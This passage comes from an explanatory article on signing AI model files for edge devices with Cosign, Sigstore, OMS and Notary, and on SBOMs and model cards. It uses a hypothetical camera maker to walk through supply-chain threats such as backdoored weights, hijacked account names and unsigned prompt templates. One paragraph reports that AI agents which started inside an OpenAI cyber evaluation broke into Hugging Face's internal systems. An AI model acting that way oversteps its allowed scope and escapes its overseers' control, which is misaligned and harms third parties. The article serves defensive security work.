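# Signing and provenance of AI models for edge devices: Cosign signatures, software bills of materials and model cards

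## What can go wrong between training a model and running it on an edge device?

Edge inference means running an AI model on a device close to where the data is produced, such as a camera, vehicle or factory gateway, instead of sending the data to a data centre. The model reaches the device as a set of files. The largest holds the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. Smaller files hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Security specialists call any such file or set of files an artifact. Several organisations usually handle the artifacts before a device loads them, and each organisation could alter a file or describe it wrongly.

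Companies rely mainly on three tools to guard against these problems. Cosign, a command-line program from the open-source project Sigstore, creates and checks digital signatures on files and container images. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, and newer versions of the format also cover models and datasets. A model card is a document from a model's maker that describes the model's purpose, training, test results and limits. How much each tool helps depends on where the problem starts.

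### From dataset to camera

A hypothetical manufacturer makes inspection cameras that photograph parts on a production line and output a short note on any defect. The manufacturer downloads an open model, one whose weights anyone may copy, with 3 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the file takes up about 6 GB. The manufacturer fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on the manufacturer's own photographs of good and bad parts. It then quantizes the model, storing each weight in fewer bits (a little over five on average), which shrinks the file to about 2 GB. Finally, it packages the file with the software that runs it and sends the package to 10,000 cameras.

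This division of labour is normal. In an April 2025 post on model signing, Google described three stages for a typical application: one team trains a large base model, another fine-tunes it, and the result goes into a product. The teams sometimes belong to different companies, and they pass the model along through hubs, which are public or internal model repositories. The camera company's chain has seven steps.

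| Step | Who controls it | How a file could change | How a record could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The people who collect the data, and whoever hosts it | A host swaps images after the authors have listed them | The documentation names a dataset that the maker used only in part |
| Base model | The outside laboratory that trained it | An insider edits the weights before release | The model card gives a test score from another version |
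| Fine-tuning | The manufacturer's machine-learning team | An employee tampers with the training code or a saved copy of the model | The training log names the wrong base model |
| Conversion | The manufacturer, with other people's tools | A compromised tool writes altered weights | The 2 GB file inherits the test scores of the 6 GB one |
| Registry | A hub operator or cloud provider | An intruder replaces a file | A stranger publishes under a familiar name |
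| Update server | The manufacturer or a contractor | An intruder sends out a modified package | The server offers an old version as the newest |
| Device | The customer, and anyone who can reach the camera | Someone rewrites the camera's storage | The camera reports a version that it does not run |

A model card can be false even if nobody has attacked the model or tampered with its files. If an engineer tests a model, converts it, and then copies the earlier test scores into the model card, those scores are for the unconverted model, not the one that shipped.

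Outsiders can also interfere, sometimes as early as the training data. A dataset may be little more than a list of web addresses. According to *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), earlier work by Carlini and colleagues found that anyone who obtains an expired domain can change the data behind it. Google warned that some formats for saving models let an attacker hide program code in the file, and that a tampered model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.

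An attacker could tamper with a model while it is being converted for the device. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the toolchains for training, optimizing and deploying models among the weak points of the supply chain, along with model repositories, software dependencies and training data. The camera company's conversion tool rewrites every weight, so nobody expects its output to match its input, and a malicious change would not look odd.

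### Why a camera is harder to protect than a server

A contractor with a ladder can reach an inspection camera above a production line more easily than a server in a locked room. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes edge devices as nearly impossible to secure physically. It adds that they often run on batteries or in sealed cases with only passive cooling, and have little computing power to spare to monitor themselves. The paper concludes that traditional software defences do not work at the edge. That seems too strong for signatures, since a device can check a signature once per update or once per start, while continuous monitoring uses power all day. However, a person who can rewrite the camera's storage may also be able to rewrite the program that checks the signature.

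Edge devices also have limited memory and storage, as *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) notes in its review of attacks on them. A camera that keeps its previous model as a fallback needs room for 4 GB of weights instead of 2 GB.

The network can also cause problems. *TriCloudEdge* (2026) lists the load of distributing models among the difficulties of edge AI. In the invented example, one update to 10,000 cameras moves 20 terabytes, and a single camera on a 5-megabit-per-second line needs almost an hour to download its copy. Connections may drop partway through, and *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) notes that intermittent connectivity also makes it harder for devices to work together to detect an attack.

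Some devices have no network connection. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) sorts deployments into five regimes, from C0 (always connected to the cloud) to C4 (air-gapped, so people carry every transfer across by hand). The scheme is the paper's own proposal, not a standard. Its most useful observation is that the main threat shifts from data leaking out over the network in connected deployments to threats brought in by updates, memory sticks and insiders in disconnected ones. The origin of a camera's model files therefore matters more when the camera is cut off from the internet.

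These risks grow as a device ages. A factory may keep a camera for ten years, and in that time a signing key can leak, the engineer who understood the update process can leave, and the account that published the base model can disappear.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Suppose a tiny model has three weights, stored as the bytes 12, 200 and 7. A crude fingerprint is their sum, 219. If someone changes 200 to 201, the sum becomes 220, which reveals the change. But if an attacker also changes 7 to 6, the sum is 219 again and the check misses both changes.

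A cryptographic hash function closes that loophole. It is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, a property known as collision resistance. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. For a file containing only the word "hello", the digest begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", which differs in one byte, it begins 185f8db3. Changing one byte in the cameras' 2 GB of weights also produces a very different digest.

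An intruder who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash printed beside it too. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of linked keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but making a new one requires the private key.

RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows the idea with small numbers. Let the public key be the pair (3, 33) and the private key the number 7. If the file's hash is 4, the maker raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder:

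4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

A camera that holds the public key raises the signature to the 3rd power and again takes the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back the hash, 4.

If someone changes the file, its hash might change from 4 to 5, which no longer matches the signature. To forge a signature for the new file, the attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Trial and error quickly finds 14. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes the search infeasible. Newer schemes use different arithmetic but still have one key for signing and another for checking.

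The camera still needs a way to verify whose public key it holds. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or automated system. An impostor can generate a key pair in a second, but getting a certificate in the camera company's name should be much harder, and the whole arrangement depends on that difficulty.

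Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and what has happened to it since. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for example about its provenance, contents or test results.

Signers also have to decide which files to cover. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends one signature over a list of hashes for all of a model's files. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), deployments commonly have signatures for only part of the release, such as the weights or the container image, and people keep editing templates and metadata afterwards. The paper's attack uses those unsigned files, so it cannot work if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user verifies all of it when running the model. For the cameras, the signature should therefore cover both the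 weights and the text template that frames each request to the model.

### What has gone wrong so far

The best-known sabotage case happened during training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. ByteDance also said that the episode had not affected its commercial projects or large language models, and that online reports of the damage were exaggerated (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging code tampering in June and July 2024 (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). These accounts describe interference with training code and do not mention altered files in a released model.

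Gan and Ghodsi cite the ByteDance case, in which an intern interfered with training, as an example of what missing authenticity checks make possible. The example is only partly convincing, because a signature on the finished weights would have been valid even though the model had been sabotaged. CoSAI advises makers to sign as early as they can, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, but signing finished weights early would not protect against interference during training. Signed training code might have helped, provided the intern had no authority to sign it.

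In July 2026, an intruder broke into internal systems at Hugging Face, which runs a large public hub for models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused one of its processing machines to run hostile code, and an autonomous AI agent system then spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the demonstration apps it hosts), and verified that its own container images and packages were clean. Days later, OpenAI stated that its own models had driven the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Both were running with reduced refusals for hacking tasks. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had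 started out inside an OpenAI cyber evaluation.

As far as Hugging Face could tell, no public model file changed. On the Monday after, the camera company could check its base model for itself in about a minute if it had recorded the file's hash when it first downloaded it, or if the laboratory had signed the release. Otherwise it had to rely on Hugging Face's assessment.

A model's name can come to refer to a different model without anyone altering the original files. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and a model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that once an author deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name. To demonstrate this, the security researchers did so themselves and uploaded a model containing code that gave them access to the machine running it. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry,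 two cloud services that offered the original models in their catalogues, then deployed the substitutes. The researchers later removed the harmful code. Thousands of open-source projects also referred to models by names that a stranger could claim. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose author's account no longer exists and blocks their deployment.

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request one exact version of a model and, for sensitive uses, to keep their own copy. A signature check would also stop the swap, but only if the user knows which signer to expect, because the new owner of an old account name can validly sign a malicious file with their own identity.

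### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI's paper builds on this last point by treating every signature as a claim by somebody. It sorts claims about models into three kinds, each ending with "as attested by identity A".

An integrity claim is that the model has a certain hash. For the camera company, the claim is that this is the 2 GB file it released, according to its release system. A provenance claim is that the model was made by a certain process from certain inputs, for example that the company made the 2 GB file from its fine-tuned 6 GB file with a specific version of a conversion tool. A property claim is that the model has some quality, for example that it finds 97% of the cracks in a fixed set of test photographs.

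A buyer can check some of these claims more fully than others. A camera can test an integrity claim completely by recomputing the hash. The factory could in principle test a property claim, but it would need the same photographs and the time to run them. Provenance is the hardest to check independently, because that requires having the inputs and repeating the process, and no camera company will do that for the training of the base model. Where the buyer cannot check a claim, the signature shows only who made it, and it verifies even if the claim is false. CoSAI acknowledges this. In its scheme, the user first decides which identities to trust, then checks the signature, and trusts an identity less if one of its claims turns out to be false. CoSAI's paper also states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

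An unsigned model card can be copied and attached to different files. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that imitated an OpenAI release and carried malware. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. They did not need to touch OpenAI's own files. The page showed about 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down, though HiddenLayer considers that figure almost certainly inflated. Much of the card may well have been true of the real model, but nothing tied it to the files on offer.

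The camera company relies on the laboratory's claims about the base model and makes new ones each time it fine-tunes or converts the model. A sensible policy would name the trusted identities in advance, accepting base weights only with the laboratory's signature and camera packages only with that of the company's own release system. CoSAI says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, but this holds only for users who verify the signature against the right identity. Even then, a hub or update server can withhold a new version or supply an old one whose signature is still valid.

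## How is a model signed with Cosign, and what does the signature prove?

Cosign lets the camera company identify itself as a signer in two ways. The company can keep one private key for years and build the matching public key into every camera, but it then has to guard the private key file. Alternatively, it can have Sigstore tie each signature to a login at a provider such as Google or GitHub, in which case it has to guard that account.

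### Signing with a stored key

According to Sigstore's *Signing with Self-Managed Keys*, the command `cosign generate-key-pair` asks for a password and writes two files, `cosign.key` for the private key and `cosign.pub` for the public one. The company can also have a key management service create and hold the private key, which keeps it off employees' laptops. It then signs its weights:

```
cosign sign-blob --key cosign.key --bundle weights.sigstore.json weights.bin
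```

A blob is any file whose contents Cosign does not interpret. Cosign hashes the 2 GB file, signs the hash and writes the signature to a small file that is distributed with the weights. A camera with `cosign.pub` in its firmware can check the signature as in the RSA example, but Cosign defaults to ECDSA, a newer scheme that uses elliptic curves and much shorter keys.

This method is risky because the private key has to stay secret for a long time. A thief who copies it can sign malicious weights, and every camera will accept them. The company may not find out for months. Once it does, it has to replace the public key on 10,000 cameras, including any that have no network connection.

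### Signing with a login

Sigstore's alternative is keyless signing. The name is a little misleading, because Cosign does create a key, but it throws the key away almost at once. Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describe the procedure, which runs as follows for the cameras' weights:

1. Cosign obtains an identity token. An employee gets one by logging in through a browser, and an automated job gets one from the service that runs it. The token names the account and the provider, and the provider signs it. The protocol behind this exchange is OpenID Connect, which many websites use for their "log in with Google" buttons.
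2. Cosign creates a new key pair in memory. It signs the account name from the token with the new private key, to prove that it holds that key.
3. Cosign sends the token, the public key and this small signature to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio downloads the provider's own public keys, checks that the token is genuine, and then checks the small signature.
4. Fulcio issues a certificate that binds the public key to the account and the provider. It enters the certificate in a public log before handing it over.
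5. Cosign signs the hash of the weights and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. Rekor records them with the time.
6. Cosign discards the private key and writes everything a verifier needs into one file, the bundle.

The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. The private key is never written to disk, so an attacker who breaks into the build machine a week later cannot steal it.

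Rekor's entries are public. They contain hashes, not the model itself, but Sigstore warns signers that an entry may include their email address. A company that objects to this can run its own copies of Fulcio and Rekor, or sign from an automated job, whose certificate names a code repository and a workflow (the script that builds and releases the software) instead of a person. An automated job suits the camera company better anyway, because the identity in the certificate stays the same when an employee leaves.

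A verifier does not need to download the whole log to confirm that an entry is in it. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which combines their hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

To prove that c is in the log, Rekor supplies d and H(a, b). The verifier hashes them with c and compares the result with the root, which Rekor has signed. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for a log of a billion entries contains about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte. If Rekor's operator later changed the first entry, the root would change, and anyone who had kept an old root could detect the change.

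### What a verifier checks, and why it must know the signer

A full check of a keyless signature has six parts.

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| The file's hash matches the signed hash | An altered file |
| The signature fits the public key in the certificate | A forged signature |
| Fulcio issued the certificate and entered it in the certificate log | A home-made or secretly issued certificate |
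| Rekor's entry matches the file, signature and certificate | A signature that nobody else could see |
| The signing time falls within the certificate's 10 minutes | Later use of an expired certificate |
| The account and provider are the expected ones | A valid signature by somebody else |

For these checks, the verifier needs Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key. Sigstore distributes both through a trust root, and five keyholders from different companies and universities maintain it, according to Sigstore's *Security model*.

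A certificate that lasts 10 minutes can support a signature for years because the time check uses the time when the log recorded the signature, not the current date. Suppose Fulcio issues a certificate at 14:00:00 and the log records the signature at 14:00:07. A camera that checks the signature three years later compares 14:00:07 with the certificate's validity period, 14:00:00 to 14:10:00, and accepts it.

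The last row matters most in practice. Fulcio gives a certificate to anyone who can log in. An attacker can alter the cameras' weights, sign them with a new Google account, and produce a bundle that passes the first five checks without forging anything. Only the expected identity gives the attacker away. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* therefore has the user supply both the signer's identity and the issuer, meaning the provider that vouched for it:

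```
cosign verify-blob weights.bin --bundle weights.sigstore.json \
  --certificate-identity "$IDENTITY" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER"
```

Fixing the signer's identity and the issuer in advance is called pinning. Users need to pin the issuer because more than one provider may be able to vouch for the same email address. IBM signs its Granite models as granite.preview@ibm.com through its own login service, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to specify both the address and the issuer. A user who pinned only the address would be relying on every provider that Fulcio accepts to check addresses as carefully as IBM does.

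Users can also pin an identity too loosely. In *How to Verify File Signatures with Cosign*, Chainguard, which sells hardened software packages, accepts signatures from only one workflow file on the main branch of one repository. In an example that verifies a Java library, Sigstore uses a pattern that accepts any workflow in the right repository. That pattern still works if the maintainers rename the workflow file, but it also accepts signatures from a test workflow that more people can edit. A pattern can also match the wrong account by mistake. If the camera company's account were called `lineview` and its pattern only required the account name to start with `lineview`, a stranger could register `lineview-models` and pass verification.

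A signature helps only users who know which identity to expect. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends that projects publish this identity somewhere easy to find that only trusted people can update, as the Python Software Foundation does with a table of its release managers' addresses and login providers. Publishing it only on the model's page on a public hub is risky, because an intruder who replaces the model there can probably edit the page too.

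An attacker who takes over the real account passes all six checks. The logs can reveal the attack but do not prevent it. The company has to monitor them for signatures in its own name, because Fulcio does not. Sigstore also acknowledges that misconduct by its own services could go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs. An insider with access to the release workflow can still release new models under the company's signature, and the company will find out afterwards only if it is monitoring the logs. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it argues that logging means a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company".

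### One file or an entry in a registry

Many companies deliver models through an OCI registry, a server that stores container images and other artifacts in formats set by the Open Container Initiative (OCI). The registry identifies each artifact by its hash. An artifact has a manifest, a short text file that lists the hash of each part. The command for signing these artifacts is `cosign sign`, not `cosign sign-blob`, and it signs the hash of the manifest. One signature covers all the parts because a changed part would no longer match its hash in the manifest.

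If the company uses `sign-blob`, it has to deliver the bundle alongside the file, whereas `sign` attaches the signature to the artifact in the registry, where other tools can find it.

Registries also let people refer to an artifact by a tag, such as `latest`, which its owner can move to a different artifact. Sigstore advises signing by hash, because the tag may move after an engineer tests the artifact and before Cosign signs it.

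A registry signature applies to the artifact as the registry stores it. Once a camera has unpacked the image, it runs ordinary files from its own storage, and someone could change those without touching the registry. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, a preview of a signing tool, can detect such changes by comparing a folder on disk with a signed image.

### Which versions are current

Cosign 3 came out in October 2025. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* explains that most of its features were optional in version 2.6 and are now on by default. Cosign 3 writes the single-file bundle instead of separate signature and certificate files. It reads the keys it should trust and the addresses of Sigstore's services from files that Sigstore can update without a new release of Cosign. Sigstore noted at the release that Cosign 3 also stores container signatures using the method in version 1.1 of the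 OCI standard.

As of early August 2026, the latest version of Cosign was 3.1.3, according to Sigstore. Version 4 will remove the old formats and about half of the command-line options. A company that wrote its release scripts for Cosign 2 will probably have to rewrite parts of them.

Verifiers need security updates too, because a camera that shipped with an old copy of Cosign still has that copy's flaws. In August 2026 Sigstore fixed a flaw that let a public key inside an old-style bundle bypass verification. The Go programming language's package index, pkg.go.dev, lists two more from the same year. In one, Cosign could under certain conditions accept any valid Rekor entry, even one for a different file. In the other, it accepted signatures with expired intermediate certificates when the user had skipped the log check.

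Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a new version of Rekor in October 2025, but most signers do not yet use it. Rekor v2 stores the log as static files, which are cheaper to serve than a live database. It takes a few seconds to respond because it processes entries in batches, and it no longer supplies signed timestamps, so Cosign fetches those from a separate service. Sigstore planned to make v2 the default on its public service but changed its mind in 2026. It now says that v1 will remain the default "for the foreseeable future", because v2 breaks older client programs and the coming move to post-quantum cryptography (schemes designed to resist quantum computers) will break them again. Users can still choose v2, as the chipmaker NVIDIA has done for one of its own tools, AICR, according to its *Rekor v2 Signing*.

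The camera company can sign with the default log today, but cameras that will stay in service for ten years should be able to check entries from both logs. Sigstore advises updating the verifying software before the signing software. This order is important with 10,000 cameras, because a camera with an old verifier would reject a valid update.

The signature scheme may also change in those ten years. Sigstore's designers fixed one algorithm, ECDSA with the P-256 curve and SHA-256, through most of the system because a choice of algorithms has often let attackers force the use of a weak one. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits has since added a restricted set of algorithms, from which Cosign users can now choose when they sign. The firm also implemented two post-quantum schemes, LMS and ML-DSA, to show that the new design could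 accommodate them.

### Why a model needs a signed list of files

Besides `weights.bin`, the camera loads a configuration file, a tokenizer and a prompt template. If the company signed each of the four files separately with Cosign, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration, and all four signatures would still be valid. If the old configuration scales the brightness of photographs differently, the camera might miss cracks. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) makes the general point that separate signatures do not show that the files belong together.

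The company could also pack the files into one archive and sign that, but as Red Hat points out, any small change would then mean signing and distributing the whole archive again. Red Hat also says that checking the archive means loading the entire model into memory, which is mistaken, because a hash function reads a file in small pieces and needs almost no memory, however large the file is. CoSAI gives another good reason to avoid a single hash. Hubs often offer the same model in several file formats, and a user downloads only one of them. With a separate hash for each file, that user can check just the files they have, and a computer can hash several large files at once.

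The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A tool hashes every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list once. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files don't change and any program that could load the model before still can.

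OMS builds the signature file from three existing formats, one inside another.

The innermost layer is an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Each statement has a subject, which identifies the artifact by its hash, and a predicate, which holds the claim about it. In OMS the claim is the list of files and hashes.

A Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) holds the statement, a label for the type of content, and the signature. The signature covers both the statement and the label, so an attacker cannot pass off signed content of one type as another.

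The outermost layer is the Sigstore bundle, the same format that Cosign 3 writes. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, which for a keyless signature is the certificate and the log entry. A company that doesn't want to use Sigstore's services can sign with a stored key or a certificate from its own certificate authority, and the bundle then carries the key or the chain of certificates. The verifier must compare a key in the bundle with one it already holds, because an attacker could make a new bundle with a new key.

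### Signing the camera model

The reference tool for OMS is a Python package, and its commands resemble Cosign's. The company puts the four files in a folder named `camera-model`, and its release workflow runs:

```
model_signing sign camera-model --signature camera-model.sig
```

The tool hashes the files, obtains a certificate from Fulcio for the workflow's identity, signs the list and records the signature in Rekor. Inside `camera-model.sig` is a statement like this one, which is shortened and has invented hashes:

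```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "camera-model", "digest": { "sha256": "9c41..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes"]
    },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json",    "digest": "51d0..." },
      { "name": "prompt.txt",     "digest": "e27b..." },
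      { "name": "tokenizer.json", "digest": "08fa..." },
      { "name": "weights.bin",    "digest": "b6c3..." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The tool computes the hash at the top, 9c41..., from the four file hashes below it. Other documents, such as a bill of materials, can use this hash as a short name for the whole model in this exact release.

To verify the model, the company's customer runs:

```
model_signing verify camera-model --signature camera-model.sig \
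  --identity "$IDENTITY" --identity_provider "$ISSUER"
```

A developer's walkthrough by hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, gives the order of the checks. The tool opens the bundle and checks the signature on the envelope before it reads the list of files. It then hashes the files on disk, compares each hash with the list, and finally checks the overall hash.

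If someone changes one word of `prompt.txt`, the signature on the list is still valid because the list has not changed, but the file's new hash no longer matches e27b..., so verification fails. Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing an IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B, deleting `config.json` and verifying the model again. The tool reported a "Signature mismatch", which could mislead an engineer into suspecting the key when the problem is with the files.

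OMS is still young. Maruseac and colleagues call it ready for adoption, and NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue with it. But the package index entry for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists the tool as alpha software, and IBM warns that its own model signing is experimental and may change in ways that break existing setups. A camera maker that builds OMS into firmware should pin the version it uses and test each upgrade.

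### Choosing between Cosign, OMS and Notary

The Notary Project offers another way to sign artifacts in a registry. Its signatures rely on conventional certificates, which a company can issue from a certificate authority it already runs. Users set a policy for which certificates to trust for which artifacts.

| Method | What it signs | How users recognise the signer | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
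| `cosign sign-blob` | One file | Stored key, or account and provider | A model that consists of a single file |
| `cosign sign` | The manifest of a registry artifact | Stored key, or account and provider | Containers, and models packed as registry artifacts |
| OMS | A list of the hashes of a model's files | Stored key, company certificate, or account and provider | A folder of files on a hub, a disk or a memory stick |
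| Notary Project | The manifest of a registry artifact | Company certificate | Companies with their own certificate authority and registry |

CoSAI recommends OMS over the alternatives. It argues that Notary does not scale to large models and requires Docker or similar tools, while most machine-learning developers prefer to share models as self-contained files. The objection about tools is reasonable. CoSAI gives no measurements for the scaling claim, which is doubtful for a model already in a registry, because there a Notary signature covers a short manifest whatever the model's size. CoSAI is also not neutral, since Mihai Maruseac of Google, one of the paper's editors, chairs the project that develops OMS.

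For the camera company, the choice depends mainly on how the files are delivered. It downloads the base model as a folder from a hub, so an OMS signature is the natural one to check. It sends its own software to the cameras as a container image, which Cosign can sign in the registry. If some factories receive updates on memory sticks, the OMS signature can be stored on the stick with the model. The company can also use both, and Red Hat's preview tool attaches OMS signatures to images in a registry. A company whose security team has long run its own certificate authority might reasonably choose Notary for the container and OMS for the model, using certificates from that authority for both.

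### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files are byte-for-byte identical to the ones that were signed, and that the signer controlled a particular key or account. A keyless signature also shows roughly when the files were signed.

The signature does not show how the signer came by those files, or whether a newer version exists. For example, updates from the software company SolarWinds carried malicious code to thousands of customers in 2020. Intruders had inserted the code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result as usual. CoSAI cites SolarWinds when it recommends short-lived certificates on the grounds that stored keys can leak, but a certificate that lasted 10 minutes would not have stopped this attack.

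Signing lets users check a model's integrity without having to trust the trainer. Sigstore says its tool also lets them check claims about provenance without that trust, but customers still have to take the company's word for which photographs it trained on. Signing also cannot protect producers from legal claims if a model fails, and a signature on a defective model is, if anything, evidence of who released it. CoSAI is therefore wrong to write that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" in such cases.

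### Files that a signature leaves out

A signature protects only the files it lists. By default, the OMS tool skips files belonging to Git, the version-control system, and IBM instructs users to ignore two such paths when they verify. Skipping these files is harmless as long as the camera never loads anything from them. But users can add any path to the list of exceptions, and an engineer trying to get rid of an error might add a file that the camera does load.

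Publishers take a greater risk when they sign a model's weights but not the text files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) tested what happens when someone changes a model's wrapper (the code and templates that prepare requests and format answers) and settings but not its weights. In the main tests on five models, the changed behaviour was visible in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence in place, and in 75% to 82% when the weights, containers or packages were signed but the wrapper and settings were not.

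The drop from the first range to the second should not count as partial protection, because a signature on the weights cannot affect what an unsigned template does. According to the paper, values fell below 100% because of how each test displayed and filtered the answers, not because the hidden change failed.

The change barely affected test scores, which is more worrying for the camera company. Accuracy moved by less than two percentage points on six benchmarks covering classification, reasoning and questions about images. The researchers used harmless changes, such as an added banner or disclaimer. A company that checked its cameras only by counting the cracks they found could miss such a change, because the output would still include the cracks, with something added around them.

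Signing the whole bundle closes this gap, although the paper argues this from the design and does not measure it in its main results. In the study's hypothetical scenario, a developer republishes a good model with altered files. That developer can sign the altered bundle too, so users still have to pin the original publisher.

For the cameras, "the whole bundle" includes more than the model folder. The code that inserts the photograph into the prompt and tidies up the answer is probably in the container image, which an OMS signature on the folder does not cover, so the company needs to sign the image with Cosign as well. Even then, a camera could end up with this month's model and last month's code, both correctly signed, which is the mixing problem again, this time between the model and the image. The company could build the model into the image so that one manifest covers everything, but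 the download would then be larger whenever the code changes. Alternatively, it could sign a short release file that gives the hashes of the image and the model that belong together, and have the camera check that file first.

### How far the tools have got

CoSAI describes three maturity levels for model signing. Level 1, basic artifact integrity, ties a model's files to the identity of its maker without interpreting their contents. Level 2, signature chaining and lineage, links signed models to each other and to what they depend on. At this level, the signature on the cameras' 2 GB model would refer to the signed 6 GB model and, through it, to the laboratory's base model. Level 3 adds structured records of how the maker developed and tested the model, which software can check against a company's rules. For example, a server cluster could refuse any model without a signed test result above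 95%.

The documentation for the OMS tools suggests they are at level 1, though CoSAI does not assign them a level. CoSAI's September 2025 paper leaves signed provenance to future releases. Maruseac and colleagues list the field for custom annotations as a future addition. According to the instructions for version 1.1.1 of the tool, the intention is to store model card information in the signature "in the future", and Red Hat's 2026 preview repeats that wording.

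A company that wants level 2 now can build part of it with other tools. Cosign can sign attestations, so the camera company could write an in-toto statement that names its finished model as the subject and lists the hashes of the base model, the training script and the conversion tool. Sigstore also has a separate project that generates such records for models built on GitHub or Google Cloud. The customer's software would still need a rule for reading the statement, and companies further up the chain would have to publish their own signed statements. If the laboratory has not signed its base model, the chain stops at the hash the camera company recorded when it downloaded the files.

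## What do a bill of materials and a model card record, and who checks them?

The camera company still has to decide what to put in its signed statement about where its model came from. Two existing documents cover most of what customers ask for: the software bill of materials (SBOM), from software security, and the model card, from machine-learning research.

### What an ordinary SBOM is for

Suppose researchers discover that version 2.3 of an image-decoding library lets an attacker take over any device that opens a specially made picture. The camera company has shipped dozens of software releases, and nobody remembers which ones contain that version. If every release has an SBOM, an engineer can search the SBOMs for the library's name and version and learn within seconds that releases 3.8 to 4.1 need a fix. A factory that holds the SBOMs can run the same search without waiting for the company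 to call.

The factory also wants to know when it can ignore a warning. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies set the current baseline in July 2026 with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It calls for a list complete enough that a recipient can rule out a newly reported flaw if the affected component isn't on it. Whoever writes the bill of materials therefore has to list the components of components too.

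The baseline has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The hash and the author's signature are new since the 2021 edition.

An SBOM that follows these rules may still leave out the model. It may omit files that are not code, and the hash field is for an "executable component artifact", whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. CISA also applies its minimum elements to AI software and mentions model cards as a possible source of further information, but it adds no fields for models or datasets. The cameras' SBOM could therefore list every library that handles the weights but omit the weights themselves.

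Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public image dataset (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., *AIBoMGen*, 2026). A company could not have used an ordinary SBOM to find out which of its products contained a model trained on that dataset.

Ordinary SBOMs also contain mistakes. CISA dropped the 2021 edition's provision for tolerating errors, reasoning that better tools now let recipients expect accurate data. But *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a test of seven open-source tools on 50 popular Rust projects, in which the tools' lists did not always match the package manager's records. There is no equivalent record for checking a model's training history.

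### How CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model

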